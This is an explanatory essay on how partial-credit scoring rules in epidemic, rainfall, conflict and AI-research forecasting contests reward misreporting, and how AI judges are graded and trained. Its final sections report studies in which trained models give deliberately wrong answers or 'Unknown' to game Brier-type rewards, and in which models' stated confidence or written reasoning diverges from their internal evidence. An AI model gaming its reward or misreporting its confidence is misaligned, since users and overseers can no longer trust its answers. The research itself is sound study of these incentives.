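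This defence has some merit. A health official can understand that a team gave 70% to the peak coming within a week of the true date, and for many decisions a week either way doesn't matter. The probability of the exact week is less useful. But this is a better argument for publishing the multibin score than for ranking teams by it. Once teams are ranked by that score, the 70% may no longer be what they believe, and the official can't tell. Bracher proposed ranking teams by a proper score, such as the ordinary logarithmic one, and reporting more readable measures beside it.

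Starting with the 2019/20 season, the CDC stopped giving credit for probability placed on bins neighbouring the correct one. Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*, attribute the change to Bracher's work and the response to it, and Osthus also gives propriety as the reason. Two years after their exchange, Bracher and Reich co-wrote *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021), which acknowledges both that the multibin score is easier for practitioners to interpret and that it is improper.

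They also note that the floor of −10 makes the ordinary logarithmic score improper. Osthus's definition of the new rule keeps the floor, so FluSight teams still had a small incentive to misreport. If a team believes a bin's probability is below about 0.012%, it can raise its expected score by reporting zero, because the floor limits its loss and it can move that probability to other bins. The expected gain is at most 0.00005 points per bin, thousands of times smaller than the gain under belief A.

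Osthus graded the 2018/19 contests under both rules to see what difference the neighbours made.

| Model | Contest | Rank with neighbours | Rank without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dante | National and regional (34 models) | 1 | 1 |
| Inferno | National and regional (34 models) | 2 | 4 |
| Dante | State (15 models) | 1 | 2 |
| Inferno | State (15 models) | 2 | 3 |

Dante was the actual winner, and Inferno is a faster model based on it that Osthus tested afterwards. The rules produced similar but not identical rankings. A score that ignores errors of up to half a percentage point measures something different from one that counts them, so the rankings could differ even if every forecast were honest. The drops therefore aren't evidence that either model's forecasts were hedged.

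Researchers have continued to seek a score that reflects usefulness since the multibin rule was dropped. *When are predictions useful?* proposes one, called the WCIS, for short-term epidemic forecasts, and analyzes its impropriety in the supplementary material. Users can at least learn about the problem there before they build a contest on the score.

### SEEPS and the desert that is always dry

The multibin score gave credit for being close, but rainfall forecasters have worried more about credit for answers that require no forecasting. In a desert where it rains on one day in ten, a model that always answers "dry" is right 90% of the time. Equitable tables remove this advantage by giving every constant answer the same average score. The most prominent one for rainfall is SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space), which Rodwell and colleagues introduced in 2010. Meteorologists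 use it to rate both traditional models, which simulate atmospheric physics, and AI models, which learn from past weather.

SEEPS sorts a day's rainfall into three categories. "Dry" means no more than 0.2 mm. The boundary between "light" and "heavy" differs from place to place, so that light rain is always twice as common as heavy rain. The penalties depend on how common each category is locally. Where half of all days are dry, they are:

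| Answer | Outcome dry | Outcome light | Outcome heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

In this climate, a third of days have light rain and a sixth have heavy rain. A model that always answers "dry" therefore has an average penalty of 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 4 = 1. Always answering "light rain" or always answering "heavy rain" also gives an average penalty of 1.

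To keep this balance in a drier place, the table needs a larger penalty for missing heavy rain. Where 80% of days are dry, answering "dry" before heavy rain is penalized 10 points, while answering "heavy" before a dry day is penalized only about 1.2. Taggart and Loveday compare forecasters who hold the same belief in different climates. Suppose the forecaster gives "dry" 40%, "light" 50% and "heavy" 10%. The expected penalties are below, with the lowest in each row in bold.

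| Local climate | Answer "dry" | Answer "light" | Answer "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry on 30% of days | **0.64** | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| Dry on 50% of days | 0.90 | **0.70** | 0.94 |
| Dry on 80% of days | 2.25 | 1.00 | **0.73** |

The best report is "heavy" in the driest of these places, where the forecaster thinks heavy rain has a one-in-ten chance, and "dry" in the wettest, where the forecaster thinks rain is more likely than not.

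The reason is that the best report under SEEPS depends on how the forecaster's probabilities compare with the local climate's. Both sets of probabilities can be added up from "dry" to "heavy". In this example, the best report is the category where the forecaster's running total first reaches or passes the climate's, which Taggart and Loveday call a crossing point. In the driest place, the forecaster's totals are 40%, 90% and 100%, and the climate's are 80%, 93% and 100%. The forecaster's total is lower until the last category, so "heavy" is best. In the wettest place, the forecaster's total is already higher at "dry", by 40% to 30%, so "dry" is best. If the totals cross more than once, the choice between the crossing points depends on the size of the penalties.

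Because the boundary for heavy rain varies between places, the same three percentages don't describe quite the same weather. Taggart and Loveday avoid this with a thought experiment in millimetres. A band of showers crosses nine places, and the forecaster gives each the same 65% chance of some rain, 23% chance of more than 5 mm and 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm. The forecast rainfall has a mean of 2.9 mm and a median of 2.5 mm. The nine climates range from rain on 10% of days to rain on 90%.

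Under SEEPS, the forecaster should predict heavy rain (more than roughly 6 mm) in the four driest places, less than 0.2 mm in the three wettest, and something in between in the other two, despite expecting the same showers in all nine. With a related equitable score that uses the exact amount, the best report falls from 11.6 mm in the driest climate to zero in the wettest. The forecaster's median, by contrast, is the same everywhere. A table that gives half credit for being one category off, like the one for the central bank, would make "light" the best report in all nine places.

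### What this means for AI weather models

Taggart and Loveday calculate the incentive but do not measure whether any AI weather model has responded to it. They warn that SEEPS would reward a model that predicts the movement of weather systems well but produces too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones.

In 2013 North and colleagues described SEEPS as "resistant to hedging". Rodwell and colleagues had tested one kind of resistance by checking whether relabelling some of a model's forecasts afterwards, such as changing "light" to "dry", could raise its score. Under SEEPS this helps only if the original label was so poor that the category it named occurred less often after the forecast than it does in general. But the test covers only forecasts that a model has already issued, while the incentive in the tables above arises when a forecaster with a given belief chooses which category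 to name.

Advocates of equitable scores have also claimed that these scores make forecasts resemble real weather in how often each amount occurs. Taggart and Loveday tested this with simulated weather that has a predictable and an unpredictable part. When the unpredictable part varies twice as much as the predictable part, forecasts of the mean vary less than half as much as the weather. By their formula, the forecasts that do best under equitable scores vary about four times as much as the weather. Neither set is realistic, but the forecasts of the mean come closer.

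Taggart and Loveday suggest scores that are consistent with the mean as one alternative to the current score, but note that these may favour smooth rainfall maps and so may benefit AI models over physical ones. An AI model's lead in rainfall could therefore depend partly on whether the organisers reward the mean or another summary of the forecast distribution.

Asking for probabilities solves the problem only if the organisers also change how they use the table. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology issues seasonal forecasts that give probabilities for low, middle and high categories. In 2005 Fawcett and colleagues graded such forecasts by weighting each category's credit in the equitable table of Potts and colleagues by its stated probability. This rule has the same flaw as the one in the central-bank example. The forecaster who believed the probabilities of low, middle and high were 5%,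 65% and 30% would expect 0.92 ninths of a point for reporting them and 1.40 ninths for claiming to be certain of "high".

Taggart and Loveday prove that an equitable rule for probabilities can be proper, but the best-known one, the diagonal score, does not penalize some large errors. Suppose temperatures at some place average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and a forecaster expects 28 degrees with a standard deviation of 4. The forecaster could report a standard deviation of 1 or 9 instead of 4 without lowering its expected diagonal score.

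### Forecasts of deaths in war

The number of deaths in armed conflict, like the amount of rain in a desert, is usually zero. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to forecast monthly deaths for every country and for small squares of land in Africa and the Middle East. In the data, 87% of the monthly figures for countries and 99% of those for the squares are zero. In an earlier contest, where teams submitted single numbers for the change in deaths, most of the models did worse on common measures than one that always predicted no change.

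The organisers concluded that they should not ask for single numbers. Suppose one country has a 40% chance of three deaths next month and otherwise none, and another has a 1% chance of 120 deaths and otherwise none. An early-warning system exists to find risks like the second country's 1% chance of a massacre. But both countries have a mean of 1.2 deaths, and a median and most likely number of zero, so no rule that elicits one of these summaries can reward a forecaster for telling them apart, however it distributes partial credit.

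VIEWS therefore asks each team for 15 to 1,000 random draws from its belief about each place and month. The second country would appear as a long list of zeros with an occasional 120. The organisers can use the draws to calculate any score they need, including scores that depend on rare, extreme outcomes. In the 2023/24 contest, 13 teams entered 24 models.

Teams could still submit a single number, which the organisers turned into probabilities by assuming a Poisson distribution with that average. If a team submitted 1.2 for the second country, the conversion would give a 30% chance of no deaths and practically no chance of 120, even though the team believed the chance of no deaths was 99%. Hegre and colleagues warned entrants that the conversion probably understates uncertainty, and invited anyone concerned to send draws instead.

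## What happens when AI judges give partial credit or are graded by it?

A formula can grade a number or a probability but can't determine whether a sentence came true, so organisers who ask for free-text forecasts often use an AI judge, a language model that marks each answer against what happened. Researchers then grade the judge, usually by comparing its marks with people's marks for the same answers. Partial credit can distort both steps by rewarding forecasters for writing vaguely and judges for giving marks that differ from their own assessments.

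### Broad predictions match more papers

A broad prediction is at least as likely to come true as any narrower one it covers. For example, "researchers will publish new attacks on chatbots" comes true whenever "researchers will publish an attack that plans its tactics over several turns" does, and in many other cases. If a judge gives both the same credit, choosing the broader one never lowers a forecaster's expected score.

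Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, ran into this problem with their benchmark, IdeaForecastBench. In each round, a model reads a research community's papers up to a cutoff date and predicts five ideas that the community will take up over the next four months or so. The benchmark has 624 rounds, one for each combination of 52 machine-learning topics and 12 monthly cutoffs.

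For each idea, software finds the ten most similar later papers. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each paper from 0 to 3 on three criteria: whether it shares the idea's problem, whether it shares the idea's method, and how closely it realises the core of the idea (specificity). The idea earns credit if a paper gets at least 5 of the 6 points for problem and method and at least 2 for specificity. Credit is all or nothing, but a paper that only partly realises the idea counts as much as one that matches it closely, so the threshold works like generous near-miss credit.

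The table shows three models using the most successful method, summarising recent papers before predicting. GPT-4.1-mini rated the breadth of a sample of forecasts without seeing the later papers or knowing which model had written each forecast.

| Model | Rounds with a credited idea | Share of the five ideas credited | Breadth, from 0 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | 29.7% | 3.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.9% | 52.8% | 6.58 |
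| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.4% | 55.3% | 6.48 |

The two small open Qwen2.5 models easily beat GPT-4.1 and wrote much broader forecasts. Across all 832 rated forecasts, the narrowest group matched a later paper 20.5% of the time and the broadest group 40.6%. Breadth and matching were weakly correlated (0.17), and differences between models and topics may explain part of the correlation.

Li and colleagues then required the full 3 points for specificity. The lead of Qwen2.5-7B over GPT-4.1 in the first column shrank only from 19.2 to 16.3 percentage points, and the larger model kept a lead of 18.1. The stricter threshold doesn't remove the advantage of breadth, so these leads may not reflect real foresight. The judge's specificity points measure how well a paper fits the idea, and a paper can fit a vague idea perfectly. For example, any paper that improves the memory of AI agents fully realises the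 forecast "better memory for AI agents". Li and colleagues conclude that they can't say how much of the lead comes from breadth, and that finding out would take an experiment that controls how specific the forecasts are.

Each paper counts only once per round, so five copies of an idea can't all earn credit for the same paper. However, if five of the ten papers found for a broad idea pass the threshold, five rewordings of that idea could each earn credit for a different one. A wrong idea also scores no lower than an empty slot, so a forecaster should always submit five ideas.

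A clearer definition of a match might help, but people also struggle to judge matches. In an earlier version of the study, eight annotators judged pairs of ideas and papers, and their agreement was only 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Half a point for a partly supported claim

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit explicitly. The benchmark has 500 tasks about where AI research is heading, such as choosing the direction most likely to gain momentum. For one of its scores, software splits each answer into claims, and a judge gives each claim 1 point if later evidence supports it, 0.5 if the evidence partly supports it and 0 otherwise. The average is the answer's precision. The judge also gives 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well the answer covers each claim on a hidden list of correct claims, and these scores give the recall. The final score is F1, which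 combines precision and recall and which FutureX and FutureWorld also use for multiple-choice questions.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a particular technique has a 40% chance of becoming standard, and expects no credit for naming it if it doesn't. Naming the technique earns an expected 0.4 points, while writing that "methods of this general kind will spread" earns 0.5 if the judge is certain to call that partly supported. To maximize its expected score, the forecaster should therefore name the technique only if it is more than 50% sure the technique will become standard.

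The rule for adding a claim is the same as for ticking an extra option on a multiple-choice question. If each claim earns as much credit for support as it adds to coverage, another claim raises the expected score when its expected credit is more than half the current expected F1. The systems that Tian and colleagues tested had average F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.64, so the threshold for a typical answer is around 0.3. A vague claim that will certainly earn half a point exceeds this threshold, as long as it partly covers something on the list that the answer would otherwise miss.

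Repeating a correct claim can also raise the score, because the formula doesn't discount repeats. An answer with four claims, two of them supported, and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.5. If the forecaster rewords one of the supported claims four more times, six of the eight claims are supported, so precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.6. This works only if the software counts the rewordings as separate claims.

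ForeSci has a second score for some of its tasks. It compares each part of the hidden target with the most similar claim in the answer and ignores the other claims, so an extra claim can raise the score but never lower it.

Tian and colleagues didn't test whether any system exploits these rules, but one of their results suggests that vague answers often score poorly. They rated how far each answer's level of detail was from that of the reference decision, and answers with moderate or severe mismatches scored substantially lower on both measures. The rating covers answers that were too narrow as well as too broad, so it doesn't isolate the effect of vagueness.

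### One match for each prediction

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *Vela*. They train and test models on predicting what users of a social media platform will do next, such as which products they will buy. When the prediction is free text, an AI judge pairs each predicted item with at most one real item, and each real item with at most one prediction. A pair either matches or doesn't, and the judge is told that a similar topic is not enough. A program then calculates F1, and every unmatched prediction lowers precision.

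If the user buys a 20-litre daypack, "hiking gear" should earn no credit, and a model that lists both "daypack" and "small hiking backpack" can earn credit only once. The questions also specify the level of detail. Purchase questions ask for products, while questions about which accounts a user will follow ask only for the accounts' themes. Specifying the level of detail for a free-text forecast serves the same purpose as telling a numeric forecaster whether to report the mean or the median.

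Under the strict rule, a forecaster that names the wrong brand of daypack may score no better than one that predicts an unrelated product. The rule also leaves the incentive to add guesses, which comes from F1 and not from the matching. Training can pass that incentive on to a model. Xiao and colleagues built their training data by having a model write four answers to each task and considering only the highest-scoring one, which favours lists of whatever length scores best under F1.

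Training on about 75,000 such answers raised a model's score on their own test from 51.5 to 63.0. The model also improved on outside tests with fixed answers, including one in science, so a better choice of list length can't fully explain the gains. Comparing how many items the model listed before and after training would show whether list length contributed. Vela's other questions, which ask a model to summarise or explain a user's behaviour, still allow partial credit on each criterion.

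### How to grade a judge on a five-point scale

Many AI judges score answers on an ordered scale. In *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), for example, a judge scores forecasters' explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logical consistency. To check these scores, Ahamed and colleagues compared how two AI judges ranked the same answers and found a rank correlation of 0.84. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that raised every 1 to a 2 and lowered every 5 to a 4 would get the same correlation if it kept the answers in the same order.

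Other measures depend on the distance between the judge's mark and a human's, and so give the judge partial credit:

- Within-one agreement is the share of marks that are equal to the human mark or one step away.
- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two marks.
- Quadratic weighted kappa compares the average squared distance with what it would be if someone shuffled the judge's marks at random among the answers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The human annotators in ForeSci reached 0.82 on a seven-point scale.

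Suppose a judge reads an answer that relies on a source it can't check. A human expert would probably give the answer a 5 if the source is real and a 1 if it is invented. The judge assigns a 45% chance to a 5, a 45% chance to a 1, and a 10% chance to a 3. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Judge's mark | Exact agreement | Within-one agreement | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
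|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | **45%** | 45% | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 or 4 | 0% | **55%** | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | **1.8** | **3.6** |

Suppose a judge thinks an answer is almost certainly either excellent or worthless. If it is graded on absolute or squared error, it should still give a 3, which a reader would take to mean that the answer is mediocre. As with any forecaster, the best report is the median of its belief under absolute error and the mean under squared error, and here both are 3. Under within-one agreement, it should give a 2 or a 4, even though it is sure no human would give either mark.

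A judge scored on within-one agreement never gains by using the ends of a five-point scale, since a 1 agrees with human marks of 1 and 2, while a 2 agrees with those and with 3 as well. A useless judge can also score well on this measure. If humans give marks of 1 to 5 to 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of answers respectively, a judge that always gives a 3 has a within-one agreement of 80% but a weighted kappa of zero.

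### Weighted kappa can reward bolder marks

Quadratic weighted kappa is harder to analyse because the credit for one mark depends on all the others. It equals

κ = 1 − M/R,

where M is the average squared distance between the judge's marks and the humans', and R is the same average after shuffling. R is the variance of the judge's marks plus the variance of the human marks plus the squared difference between their averages. A judge can therefore raise κ by reducing M, or by spreading out its marks to increase R.

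In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, half are weak and half are strong. Humans give 40% of the weak answers a mark of 1, 50% a 2 and 10% a 5. They give 40% of the strong answers a 5, 50% a 4 and 10% a 1. The judge can tell only whether each answer is weak or strong.

| Judge's marks | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error | M | R | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for weak, 4 for strong | **50%** | **0.7** | **1.3** | 3.5 | 0.63 |
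| 1 for weak, 5 for strong | 40% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 6.5 | **0.68** |

For a weak answer, the most likely mark, the median and the rounded mean are all 2. Yet the judge gets a higher kappa by giving a 1, even though this makes its errors larger.

If marks didn't have to be whole numbers, the best mark would be a + (m − a)/κ, where a is the average human mark, m is the mark the judge expects for this answer and κ is the highest kappa the judge can reach. Because κ is below 1, the best mark is further from the average than m is, unless m equals a. For the weak answers, the best mark is about 1.4, while the expected mark is 1.9. In the example of the unchecked source, the best mark would still be 3 if human marks average 3, but it would be 2 if they average 4 and the judge can reach a kappa of 0.5.

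Among distance-based measures for grading a judge, mean absolute error and within-one agreement can both favour marks closer to the middle of the scale, while weighted kappa can favour marks closer to the ends.

### Do AI judges crowd their marks?

Researchers have often found that AI judges' marks cluster towards the centre of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found this, nearly all of them on tasks such as rating summaries and dialogue.

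In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), humans and an AI judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, marked 2,830 pairs of a good and a bad answer. With marks converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the humans averaged 0.97 for the good answers and 0.12 for the bad ones, a gap of 0.85. The judge averaged 0.86 and 0.39, a gap of 0.47. However, the judge ordered 97.5% of the pairs as the humans did and contradicted them on only nine. Most of the remaining differences were ties.

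Compression like this isn't necessarily misreporting. When human marks are close to the ends of the scale, almost any error moves a judge's mark toward the middle. An uncertain judge that honestly reports its expected mark will also give less extreme marks than the humans. If it thinks an answer has an 80% chance of deserving 1 and a 20% chance of deserving 0, its expected mark is 0.8.

AI judges' marks don't always cluster in the middle, either. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a preference for 4. Changing the order of the marking criteria or the labels for the marks usually had little effect on the overall distribution, but the mark attached to a reference answer in the prompt had a large effect. Distance-based grading is only one possible cause of the preference for 4, which could also come from patterns in the training data or from the prompt.

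Nobody appears to have run an experiment that would separate these causes. A researcher could tune the same judge twice on the same human marks, once for absolute error and once for exact agreement, and compare how often each version gives a 3. The incentive to crowd follows from arithmetic, but its effect on real judges is unknown without such a test.

### Training judges to be close

Developers train AI judges with rewards that depend on how close their marks are to a target. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a judge with a full mode and a quicker one. In part of the training, the quick mode's reward is highest when its mark matches the full mode's, and falls linearly to zero as the gap between the marks grows.

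The distance at which partial credit reaches zero matters, as it does for the tolerances on numeric questions. Suppose an exact match on a five-point scale earns 2 points, and the judge has the same belief as in the unchecked-source example. If the reward falls by half a point per step, a 3 earns an expected 1.1 points and a 1 or a 5 earns 1.0, so training favours the middle. If it falls by a full point per step, a 3 earns 0.2 and a 1 or a 5 earns 0.9, so training favours the ends.

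*REAL* (2026) criticises ordinary training for penalising a judge equally for every wrong mark, however far off it is. It builds on RAFT, an earlier method that instead penalises the squared gap between the human mark and the judge's expected mark, which is the average of the possible marks weighted by the judge's probabilities. *REAL* extends this method to reinforcement learning and reports better correlations with human marks. Those correlations can't show whether the judge's marks have moved closer together, because moving all the marks towards the centre in the same proportion leaves a correlation unchanged.

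A penalty based only on the expected mark also doesn't reward the judge for reporting honest probabilities. Putting all the probability on 3 and splitting it evenly between 1 and 5 give the same expected mark, and so the same penalty. Ordinary training avoids this flaw because its penalty is the logarithmic score of the probability given to the right mark, which is strictly proper. A developer can still calculate the expected mark afterwards.

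Another option is to base the reward on ranking instead of distance. In one version of the judge in *J1* (2025), the model scores two answers and earns a reward if the better one gets the higher score. This gives it no incentive to favour middling scores, but the scores only show which answer it rated higher and needn't match the marks people would give.

### Reading the probabilities behind a mark

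A language model assigns a probability to each possible mark before giving one, and researchers can often read these probabilities. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues that taking only the most likely mark throws information away. If a judge gives one answer an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 5, and another an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 1, the most likely mark is 4 for both, but the expected marks are 4.2 and 3.4.

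The expected mark has mostly done better in tests. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), which includes prompts for marking from 1 to 9, found that it beat the most likely mark. The advantage shrank when the judge reasoned step by step first, because the reasoning concentrated its probabilities on fewer marks. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that marks calculated from the probabilities usually did better than single marks. Its method combines the probabilities of several judges, giving each judge a different weight for each answer. This raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.04 over the best single judge run locally and did better in 12 of 16 settings. That gain comes from combining judges as well as from using their probabilities.

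The same applies to yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a paper realises a predicted idea. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and points out that a sampled verdict discards most of this information. A judge that gives "yes" a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% will both usually answer "yes".

Replacing the most likely mark with the expected one can itself pull marks toward the middle of the scale. The judge that couldn't check the source would go from a 1 or a 5 to a 3. An organiser can avoid this by keeping the judge's probabilities next to the mark. In a benchmark like ForeSci, the probabilities would also distinguish two kinds of claim that earn an expected 0.5 points: those the judge is certain the evidence partly supports, and those where the judge is split evenly between full support and none. A human needs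 to review the second kind. No published test appears to have tried keeping the probabilities with judges of free-text forecasts.

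## Do AI forecasters adapt their answers to the credit rule?

Arithmetic is enough to show that many credit rules reward misreporting. There is much less data on whether AI forecasters respond to that incentive, and whether any response changes leaderboard rankings. The clearest evidence of a response comes from experiments that change a model's training reward.

### Clustering on 2–1

In WorldCup Arena, Wang, Bian and colleagues had six models each answer seven questions before each of the tournament's 104 matches. Predicting which side wins after a bookmaker's handicap is worth the most, at 4 points. Predicting the combination of half-time and full-time results is worth 3. Four questions are worth 2 points each: the result, whether there will be more than 2.5 goals, whether both teams will score, and the exact score. The last question, whether the total number of goals will be odd or even,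 is worth 1 point.

All seven answers must agree with one scoreline, so the card works like a generous partial-credit rule for scorelines. Only 2 of the 16 points require the exact score. A forecast of 2–1 can still earn 13 points if the match ends 3–1.

The models predicted 2–1 in 28.0% of their scoreline picks, although no scoreline occurred in more than 13.5% of the matches. Each model forecast between 8 and 14 draws, but there were 27. The forecasts also implied fewer goals than the 303 scored. Wang, Bian and colleagues interpret these patterns as conservatism.

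But a forecaster with perfect probabilities could produce the same pattern. The 27 draws were 26% of the matches. A forecaster who correctly gave every match a 26% chance of a draw would expect 27 draws but never pick one, because at least one side would always have a 37% chance of winning. Under the Poisson model from the football section, a draw is the most likely result of an even match only if each side averages less than about 0.88 goals, and World Cup teams averaged 1.46. Always picking the bookmaker's favourite, and so never a draw, got 64.4% of results right, compared with an average of 63.9% for the models.

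The shortage of goals has a similar explanation. If both sides average 1.46 goals, the most likely score is 1–1, for a total of two goals, but the expected total is 2.9.

The card also rewards naming a winner. In the even match, each side averages 1.3 goals. If the handicap is level and goals are equally likely in either half, a 2–1 forecast earns an expected 5.58 points, compared with 5.56 for 1–0 and 4.91 for 1–1, even though 1–1 is the most likely score. If one side has a half-goal start, forecasting a 2–1 win for that side still has a higher expected score than forecasting 1–1 (6.63 points versus 6.39).

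So the crowding on 2–1 is what one would expect from a model that exploited the card, but also from one that simply picked the likelier winner and a typical score. WorldCup Arena (six models) collected no probabilities, so it is impossible to tell the two apart.

A comparison between contests suggests, but does not establish, that GPT-5.5 adapts its forecasts to the scoring rule. It forecast 1–1 in 21 of 72 group matches in Glenister's contest, but named at most 14 draws in all 104 matches here. The contests used different prompts as well as different points, so the points may not have affected its forecasts.

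### Re-scoring the same answers

Wang, Bian and colleagues added up the same answers in five ways and got three different winners. Claude Opus 4.8 led on the full scorecard, on match questions alone and in the first half of the tournament, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro led in the second half. When every match day counted equally, GPT-5.5 led and Claude fell to fifth.

None of these versions changes the weights within a match, and two of them only split the tournament by date. They show that the ranking is fragile, but not that partial credit is the cause.

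A more direct check is to recalculate the models' match totals with other weights. The paper's accuracy figures for each question make this possible, because they reproduce every total exactly if the half-time question counted in 79 of the 104 matches. The leader in each column is in bold.

| Model | Published weights | One point per question | Without the handicap | Exact scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
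| Claude Opus 4.8 | **786** | **343** | 542 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 764 | 341 | **544** | **17** |
| Kimi K2.6 | 749 | 333 | 525 | 16 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 747 | 333 | 523 | 12 |
| GLM-5.2 | 732 | 319 | 504 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 717 | 315 | 497 | 12 |

Removing the handicap puts GPT-5.5 ahead by two points but barely changes the rest of the ranking. Claude's published lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be due to luck. Resampling the matches gave a 95% interval of −49 to +94 points for that lead. The choice of weights mattered much less here than in AI World Cup 2026, where the knockout points decided the ranking.

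Recalculations like these hold the answers fixed. If the models had adapted to the published weights, they might have answered differently under the other weights, and the table can't show how.

### Does a model state what its internal activity implies?

A difference between the forecast in a model's internal activity and the forecast in its answer would be more direct evidence of misreporting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, to predict whether its answer would be correct.

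The probe's probabilities were off by 0.044 on average, and the model's stated confidence was off by 0.093. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. The researchers attribute overconfidence more to how the model reports its confidence than to a lack of self-knowledge.

This overconfidence is probably not strategic misreporting. The prompt included a Brier-type formula, a worked example and an instruction to maximise the score. Under that formula, stating 93% for answers that are right 70% of the time lowers the average score by about 0.05 points per question compared with stating 70%. If the model had an accurate estimate and was choosing its answers to raise its score, it would have stated 70%.

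It is also unclear whether the probe uncovers a hidden belief. Since it learns from correct and incorrect answers, it can learn to correct the model's overconfidence. The probe and the stated confidence were almost equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so a simple table for converting stated confidence, for example from 93% to 70%, might have worked about as well. In a separate mathematics test, with a model already trained for calibration, stated confidence adjusted in roughly this way had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

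Results for two larger models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, better support the idea that models leave something out. For these models, the probes also separated right answers from wrong ones better, which a conversion table can't do. After the researchers removed cases where the reasoning already contained the answer or its probability, this advantage was statistically clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

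The study gives a reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of honesty. The researchers removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A model could therefore respond to a credit rule without mentioning credit in its reasoning.

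### Training a model to answer wrongly

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can make a model give answers it has reason to think are wrong. The models answered questions about supplied texts and mathematics, and stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers kept the task the same and varied the reward.

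Suppose a model's only reward is the negative Brier score of its stated confidence. If it gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence, its expected reward is −0.6 × 0.4² − 0.4 × 0.6² = −0.24. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets 0, the maximum. The rule is strictly proper for the confidence in a given answer, but it rewards the model for choosing an answer that it can easily be sure is right or wrong.

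Adding a point for a right answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, provided the Brier penalty isn't too heavy. If the penalty counts double, an honest answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model then does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 (3B) on a set of text questions from which the researchers had removed some of the sources.

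| Reward | A deliberate error pays if the chance of being right is below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, confidence ignored | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 point if right, minus Brier penalty | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 point if right, minus double Brier penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 point if right, plus logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
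| Brier penalty alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell furthest under the rules that most often rewarded deliberate errors. Under the double penalty, it fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model was responding to the incentive. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Other results from the same model fit the arithmetic less well. On hard questions from one mathematics collection, the double penalty barely changed accuracy (31.9% against 32.3%), although many of those answers must have had less than a 50% chance of being right. On another collection, accuracy fell to almost zero even on easy questions, where honest answers would often have earned more. A trained model can thus respond too little or too much to an incentive, so knowing the best report isn't enough to predict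 what it will do.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in forecasting. The paper compares three rewards for a model that answers free-text questions about news events and gives a probability that its answer is right. The model was poorly calibrated when rewarded for accuracy alone. With a Brier-type reward alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its attempts. When a right answer also earned a point, the figure dropped to about 4% and accuracy rose.

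Under this Brier-type reward, an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, while "Unknown" gets 0. The difference is so small that training only weakly favours the guess. An extra point for a correct answer raises the guess's expected reward to 0.11. Without that point, the model seems to have neglected guesses with such small expected gains, which changed its answers a great deal even though guessing always had the higher expected reward.

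### What Brier-type rewards do to probabilities

Most of the forecasting systems in these studies learn from Brier-type rewards. Besides its own three models, *FutureWorld* lists two earlier examples, one trained on over 110,000 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket and the other on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. *FutureWorld*'s models trained only on yes-or-no questions, but they also improved on its daily benchmark, which gives partial credit. They can't have learned the partial-credit rules from their training, because it never used them.

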